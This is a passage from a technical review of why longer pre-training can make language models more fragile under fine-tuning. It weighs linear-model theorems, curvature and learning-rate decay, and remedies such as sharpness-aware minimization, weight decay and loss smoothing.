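"Inevitable" in Theorem 4.7 applies to fine-tuning without regularization on a task that greatly enlarges the later features. In this network, a large enough λ always removes the effect. By the condition above, it is enough for 2 + λ to be at least the largest ratio of σft to σpre, so λ = 1 would do in the example. In the ICML version, Springer and colleagues say that regularization "can prevent" catastrophic overtraining, but their discussion suggests that it may be inevitable for mismatched tasks even with regularization. The linear model supports only the first statement, unless the second means that a developer would refuse to accept the worse performance on the new task that comes with regularization.

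Despite this trade-off, a fully pre-trained network with a suitable λ can match or beat any less pre-trained network on both tasks. The fully pre-trained network starts at Apre, and changing λ moves its end point along the straight line between Aft and Apre. For any other matrix, some point on this line is at least as close to both Aft and Apre. In the example, the two-feature network at λ = 0 has a pre-training loss of 8.25 and a task loss of 9, while the three-feature network at λ = 2 has losses of 1.25 and 5.

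Overtraining in the linear model therefore depends on keeping λ fixed or choosing it for the new task alone. Watts and colleagues compared language models at equal fine-tuning loss and still found that more pre-training could leave them with a worse pre-training loss. The linear model can't produce that result, which is a serious gap between the theory and the experiments.

The linear model does reproduce a common pattern from the experiments, in which the task score keeps improving while general performance declines. In the example, a developer who judged only by the new task would choose λ = 0, which would reduce the task loss from 29.25 to 0 but raise the pre-training loss from 6 to 11.25. But the one-feature network keeps its old ability mainly because it can't learn most of the new task.

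### Learning rate and the size of the change

Springer and colleagues use λ in place of the fine-tuning learning rate, which they varied in the experiments. The theorems assume enough training steps for every learned feature to get very close to its final value, so a lower learning rate would only increase the number of steps needed to reach the same end point. In a real fine-tuning run of fixed length, a lower rate leaves the parameters closer to where they started, and λ imitates this by moving the end point.

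The proof also assumes that fine-tuning doesn't run too long. Unlearned features are tiny rather than zero, so they would grow if fine-tuning went on long enough. The proof rules this out by making the original starting values small enough that the features stay tiny for the chosen number of steps. With unlimited time and no regularization, networks with one, two or three learned features would all end at Aft, with the same pre-training loss of 11.25, so shorter pre-training would no longer have an advantage.

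Another difficulty with calling Theorem 4.6 a proof of progressive sensitivity is that progressive sensitivity concerns parameter changes of a fixed size. The theorem instead fixes the task and λ, and the size of the change grows with n because fine-tuning has more features to move. In the example with λ = 0, the parameters move a squared distance of 0.11, 1.11 and 2.18 for one, two and three features, and the damage is 1, 7.25 and 11.25. The damage per unit of squared distance therefore falls, from about 9.0 to 6.5 to 5.2.

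In the 30M language models, by contrast, fine-tuning at a given learning rate moved the parameters about equally far regardless of the token budget. The linear result for noise matches the definition more closely than the one for fine-tuning, because γ² fixes the size of the change in advance. Theorem 4.6 shows the weaker result that a fixed fine-tuning procedure does more damage the longer pre-training runs.

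Neither result depends on learning-rate decay, because the proof models pre-training as gradient flow, which follows the slope of the loss continuously and has no learning-rate schedule. Sensitivity can therefore grow without decay in principle, but this is little evidence of how much decay contributes in language models.

### Declines on the fine-tuning task

The theory explains least about the most surprising experimental result, that more pre-training can worsen performance on the fine-tuning task itself. Without regularization, fine-tuning can set every feature learned in pre-training to exactly the right value, so more pre-training always lowers the loss on the fine-tuning task. With regularization, more pre-training still lowers this loss if the fine-tuning task requires at least as much of each feature as the pre-training task did, and every feature that can cause catastrophic overtraining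 meets this condition.

The exception is a feature that the new task hardly needs. Regularization then keeps it too high, and the task loss would have been lower if the network had never learned it. The formulas imply that this happens when σft is below λσpre/(1 + 2λ), which is a quarter of σpre at λ = 0.5. This could cause the declines on RTE and TREC, but the theorems don't cover it, and it would require a different kind of mismatch from the one that raises the pre-training loss.

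Slower learning is another possible explanation, but the linear theorems don't cover it because they let fine-tuning run almost to convergence. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, prove that strong pre-training can slow down fine-tuning even when the old and new tasks are well aligned. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. Their model is nonlinear but very simple, since its output depends on the input along only one direction. Strong pre-training can prolong an early search phase in which fine-tuning makes little progress, so a run that stops after a fixed number of steps could end with a worse task score. This result is about the speed of LoRA on a toy problem, and nobody has shown that the same delay caused the declines that Springer and colleagues found with standard fine-tuning.

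## Whether curvature and learning-rate decay explain the sensitivity

The proof ties sensitivity to the number of features that a linear network has learned. For real language models, later explanations have mostly focused on sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. The sharper the model, the more its loss rises when the parameters change. Developers can influence sharpness through the learning rate, so if sharpness accounts for progressive sensitivity, they may be able to pre-train for longer without making the model more sensitive.

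### From curvature to damage

Suppose fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ. The pre-training loss L then changes by approximately

∇L·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where ∇L is the slope of the loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Late in pre-training the slope is small, so Watts and colleagues drop the first term and write the rest as

damage ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ.

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. With a distance of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, the damage is 0.02. Doubling the curvature doubles the damage, and doubling the distance quadruples it. For changes of fixed size, progressive sensitivity would be growth in κ during pre-training.

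For fine-tuning, the relevant curvature is the curvature along the path that fine-tuning takes. For random noise, it is the trace of H, which sums the curvature over all perpendicular directions. Springer and colleagues show that if the loss is exactly quadratic, noise of variance γ² in every parameter adds ½γ² times this trace to the loss. But "sharpness" most often means the top eigenvalue of H, the curvature in the steepest direction, which can change while the other two measures hardly do. For example, in a hypothetical model with one direction of curvature 1,000 and a million of curvature 0.01, doubling the steepest curvature raises the trace from 11,000 to 12,000, so the loss increase from the same noise is only 9% larger.

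### Where the formula breaks down

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues tested the quadratic approximation on three of their 30M models. They scaled up a random perturbation from near zero and compared the actual loss with the predicted loss. They then did the same along the straight line from each base model to a version fine-tuned on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. In both tests, the approximation was accurate for small changes but substantially underestimated the loss for large ones. They concluded that growing sharpness is "not a sufficient explanation" for sensitivity to fine-tuning.

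A year later Watts and colleagues, with Springer as joint senior author, ran a similar test and found an error in the opposite direction.

| | Springer and colleagues | Watts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 30M | 60M |
| Pre-training text | C4 | DCLM |
| Token budgets | 32, 64 and 128 billion | 12 to 192 billion |
| Fine-tuning data | AG News | StarCoder (code) |
| Points compared | Along a line from the base model to the fine-tuned one | End points of runs at many learning rates |
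| Actual loss after a large change | Substantially above the prediction | Usually below the prediction |

Any of these differences could matter. A quadratic also grows without limit, whereas a model that has forgotten everything does about as badly as guessing. Far enough along a sharp direction, the quadratic must therefore overestimate the loss, even if the loss first rises faster than the quadratic. The two studies might have sampled different parts of this curve, but neither shows this, so the conflict remains unresolved.

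In both the 60M and 30M models, the curvature approximation works for small changes and fails for large ones. In the 60M models trained with AdamW, it overestimated the damage by more as the token budget grew, so it predicted a steeper rise than occurred. In the 30M models, it underestimated the damage. A developer therefore can't use curvature at the starting point to predict how much damage an ordinary fine-tuning run will do.

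Curvature may still explain the direction of the trend. Watts and colleagues measured curvature along the fine-tuning path and found that it rose with the token budget. Since their approximation usually gave an upper bound on the loss, they argue that lowering the curvature should limit the damage.

### Why a lower learning rate allows more curvature

Gradient descent with learning rate η on the parabola ½hx², which has curvature h, turns x into (1 − ηh)x at each step. If h is below 2/η, x shrinks toward the minimum at zero, but above that limit every step overshoots by more than the last. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so each step multiplies x by −0.5 when the curvature is 15 and by −1.5 when it is 25.

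Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when neural networks are trained by gradient descent, the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hover there. They called this the edge of stability. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 20 to 200, which lets the network move into regions of much higher curvature.

Language model training differs from this setting in that it uses random batches, usually covers each text once, and relies on optimizers such as AdamW that already adjust for some of the curvature. The limit also applies to the steepest direction, which fine-tuning may not follow. The theory gives a reason to expect sharpening during learning-rate decay, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens and whether it does harm.

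### Released models with a late decay

Mark Rofin, Aditya Varre and Nicolas Flammarion of EPFL looked for this effect in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. Their most informative models are SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. The constant phase shows the effect of training on more tokens without lowering the learning rate.

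Computing the eigenvalues of H is impractical for models of this size, so Rofin and colleagues added tiny random noise to every parameter and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. In a 14M model, where they could also compute the top eigenvalue, the two measures followed each other closely.

In both large models, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the learning rate fell. The researchers then fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps. Forgetting jumped at the same point in pre-training, and so did the amount that fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations.

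This sharpness estimate is a noise test similar to the one on the small models, but with very weak noise. The curves are flat, so extra tokens did not noticeably increase either model's sensitivity to small random changes throughout the constant phase. This is strong evidence that sensitivity does not always grow with the token budget, though sensitivity to larger changes may still have grown.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the token budget alone, drives overtraining, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Developers often also switch to more carefully chosen text in the final phase, so the change of data could contribute to the jump.

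Rofin and colleagues tried to test directly whether learning-rate decay increases sharpness. Starting from a SmolLM3 checkpoint at step 3.8 million, they continued pre-training for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. The two sharpness curves were similar, and sharpness seemed to fall slightly. They suggest that the run was too short or that their substitute training text disturbed it. Both explanations are plausible, but this was their only experiment on a language model that varied the decay itself, and it didn't produce the predicted rise in sharpness.

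### Separating tokens from decay

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained 1B and 8B models through entire pre-training runs with a learning rate that either stayed constant after warmup or followed one of several decaying schedules. They then fine-tuned each model on instruction data, using the fine-tuning rate that worked best for that model. The final score averages AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA (which tests for common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

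On each measure, the table gives the constant-rate model's result minus the result of the best decaying schedule. Some models also had a second stage of pre-training, on curated text, before fine-tuning.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Base benchmarks (points) | After fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, with second stage | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
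| 8B, with second stage | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

One pair of 8B models had the same first stage at a constant learning rate and differed only in whether the rate decayed to zero in the second stage. Decay raised the benchmark average by 2.1 points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 2.5 points after. Both models had the same token budget, so it can't explain the reversal. Yano and colleagues also found that decay left models in sharper regions, and that the constant rate kept its advantage in heavily overtrained models. But their final score combines instruction following with general knowledge, so it doesn't measure forgetting separately. The gain at 1B was also only 0.3 points.

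These results seem to contradict those of Qi and colleagues, whose unfinished checkpoint did much worse after fine-tuning than a model that had completed its schedule. The results may differ because Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models identically. A model whose learning rate has not decayed may need larger fine-tuning steps, which the search by Yano and colleagues would have allowed.

The strongest evidence that the token budget matters comes from the controlled runs of Springer and colleagues, in which sensitivity grew with the budget even though every run had the same peak and final learning rates. The final rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, but longer runs also spend more steps at low rates. By the formula for their cosine schedule, about 18% of each run is below a tenth of the peak rate, which is 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest. If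 a model needs time to sharpen after the rate falls, it had 32 times as much in the longest run as in the shortest.

Watts and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained 60M-parameter models on 192 billion tokens and varied only the share of training over which the learning rate decayed. Shorter decays led to less forgetting at a given fine-tuning loss. The shortest decay, 5% of training, was best for fine-tuning on code, although 20% gave the best base model.

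Their comparison across token budgets is inconclusive because they chose the peak learning rate that gave the best base model at each budget. For the 60M models, that rate fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. Their other experiments show that a lower peak makes a model forget more, so the lower peaks could account for some of the increase in forgetting they observed at larger budgets.

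A better test, which none of these studies reports, would start from one long run at a constant learning rate, branch off at several points, and give every branch a decay of the same length. The branches should be equally sensitive if only the decay matters, but later branches should be more sensitive if the token budget matters too.

### Could the model simply be full?

A rival explanation is limited capacity. A model with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to fit both its pre-training text and the new task, so the better it fits the pre-training text, the more of that fit it would lose in learning the task.

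Rofin and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete. They fine-tuned four 1B models on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates and compared the runs at equal training loss. Runs with lower rates kept more of their general performance, so fitting the new data did not require the extra forgetting seen at high rates.

They base their explanation on the first 100 steps of fine-tuning. As they lengthened a step, the model's internal representations rotated further from the originals, roughly in proportion, but each further increase in length reduced the training loss by less. Large steps therefore cause more rotation for the same total improvement. Later pre-training checkpoints, which are sharper, behaved as if the fine-tuning learning rate were higher.

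Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that doesn't hurt the new task. However, equal training loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on new examples. It also doesn't mean that the parameters moved equally far, so some of the extra forgetting may come from the parameters moving farther.

Watts and colleagues provide further evidence that capacity alone does not explain the sensitivity. They compared models of the same size and pre-training loss after fine-tuning them to the same target loss. The models pre-trained with a method that penalizes sharpness forgot less than those pre-trained with AdamW.

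Capacity may matter in other ways. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models of 100M to 1B parameters spent the first half of training on English or on other material, such as code or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. The models that started with other material finished with substantially higher English loss, which the study links to limited capacity. But this effect comes from the order of the training data, and it does little to explain why a fixed parameter change does more damage after longer pre-training.

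### Pre-training for a flatter model

If curvature causes the damage, avoiding sharp regions during pre-training should reduce it. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, tries to minimize the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current parameters. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase in the loss.
2. Move the parameters a distance ρ in that direction.
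3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them using the second gradient.

Suppose a narrow valley has a loss of 3.40 and a curvature of 400, while a broad one has a loss of 3.45 and a curvature of 40. Ordinary training favors the narrow valley because its loss is lower. SAM favors the broad valley because it takes into account how much the loss rises nearby. At ρ = 0.05, the value Watts and colleagues used, the nearby loss reaches 3.90 in the narrow valley but only 3.50 in the broad one.

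In 60M models pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, SAM cut the rise in pre-training loss after fine-tuning on StarCoder from 0.5 to 0.1, at equal fine-tuning loss. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3 instruction data, probably because that data most resembles the pre-training text. SAM also lowered curvature along the fine-tuning path, as it should if the explanation is right.

Raising the peak learning rate of AdamW had a similar effect without a new optimizer. A rate of 0.0003 gave the best base model, but higher rates lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning path and gave a better balance between learning and forgetting.

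These methods also protected models from quantization, which rounds the parameters to fewer bits to save memory. Like noise, it tests the parameters' fragility directly, without involving a new task. Watts and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization did much more damage at high token budgets, where SAM reduced the added loss by a factor of two to three. Rofin and colleagues cite a finding by Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), that quantization error also increases when the learning rate decays.

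SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Using it only while the learning rate decays adds about 10% more computation and keeps much of the benefit. Watts and colleagues tested this by taking OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and training it on 50 billion more with either SAM or AdamW. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model had a slightly lower benchmark average, 42.9 against 43.2. It then forgot 31% less than the AdamW model when both were fine-tuned to a similar loss on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu-3.

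The result for the fourth dataset, MusicPile, is less clear. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement on it, but the results section describes SAM as more robust on all four datasets. MusicPile had shown one of the largest gains in the 60M models.

SAM also reduced the drop in benchmark scores from 4-bit quantization by 40%, but most of that advantage comes from GSM8K, where the AdamW model's score fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model's fell only from 42.5 to 35.2. The scores on the other nine benchmarks give a reduction of about 17%.

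Developers could also change the weight decay used in pre-training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models pre-trained with weight decay above the usual 0.1 often did better after fine-tuning. For a 1B model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. This is further evidence that the best base model isn't always the best one to fine-tune. But Han and colleagues measured how well models learned the new tasks, not how much they forgot, so the benefit may have little to do with progressive sensitivity.

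### Easing the switch to fine-tuning

Developers who start from a finished model can't change its pre-training, but they can change how fine-tuning begins. The loss smoothing of Patil and colleagues, which prevented the decline in OLMo-1B, minimizes

(1 − α) × pre-training loss + α × fine-tuning loss,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps.

In image-classification experiments, Patil and colleagues replaced the loss on old data with elastic weight consolidation, a quadratic penalty for changing parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. The penalty worked much less well than the loss on old data. They suspect that it approximates the old loss accurately only near the starting point, so it stops helping after the first few steps. If so, it has the same weakness as the curvature formula. Such penalties may still be useful alongside flatter pre-training, since Watts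 and colleagues found that SAM models kept their advantage over AdamW models when both used this penalty during fine-tuning.

Loss smoothing needs the original pre-training text or a reasonable substitute, and it adds computation at the start of fine-tuning. Smoothing for too long also made the new task harder for the image models to learn.

Another option is to mix post-training data, such as instruction examples, into pre-training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of this in four training pipelines. In all four, the models kept more of what they had learned in post-training when researchers later fine-tuned them on something else, and they also kept more of their pre-training ability.
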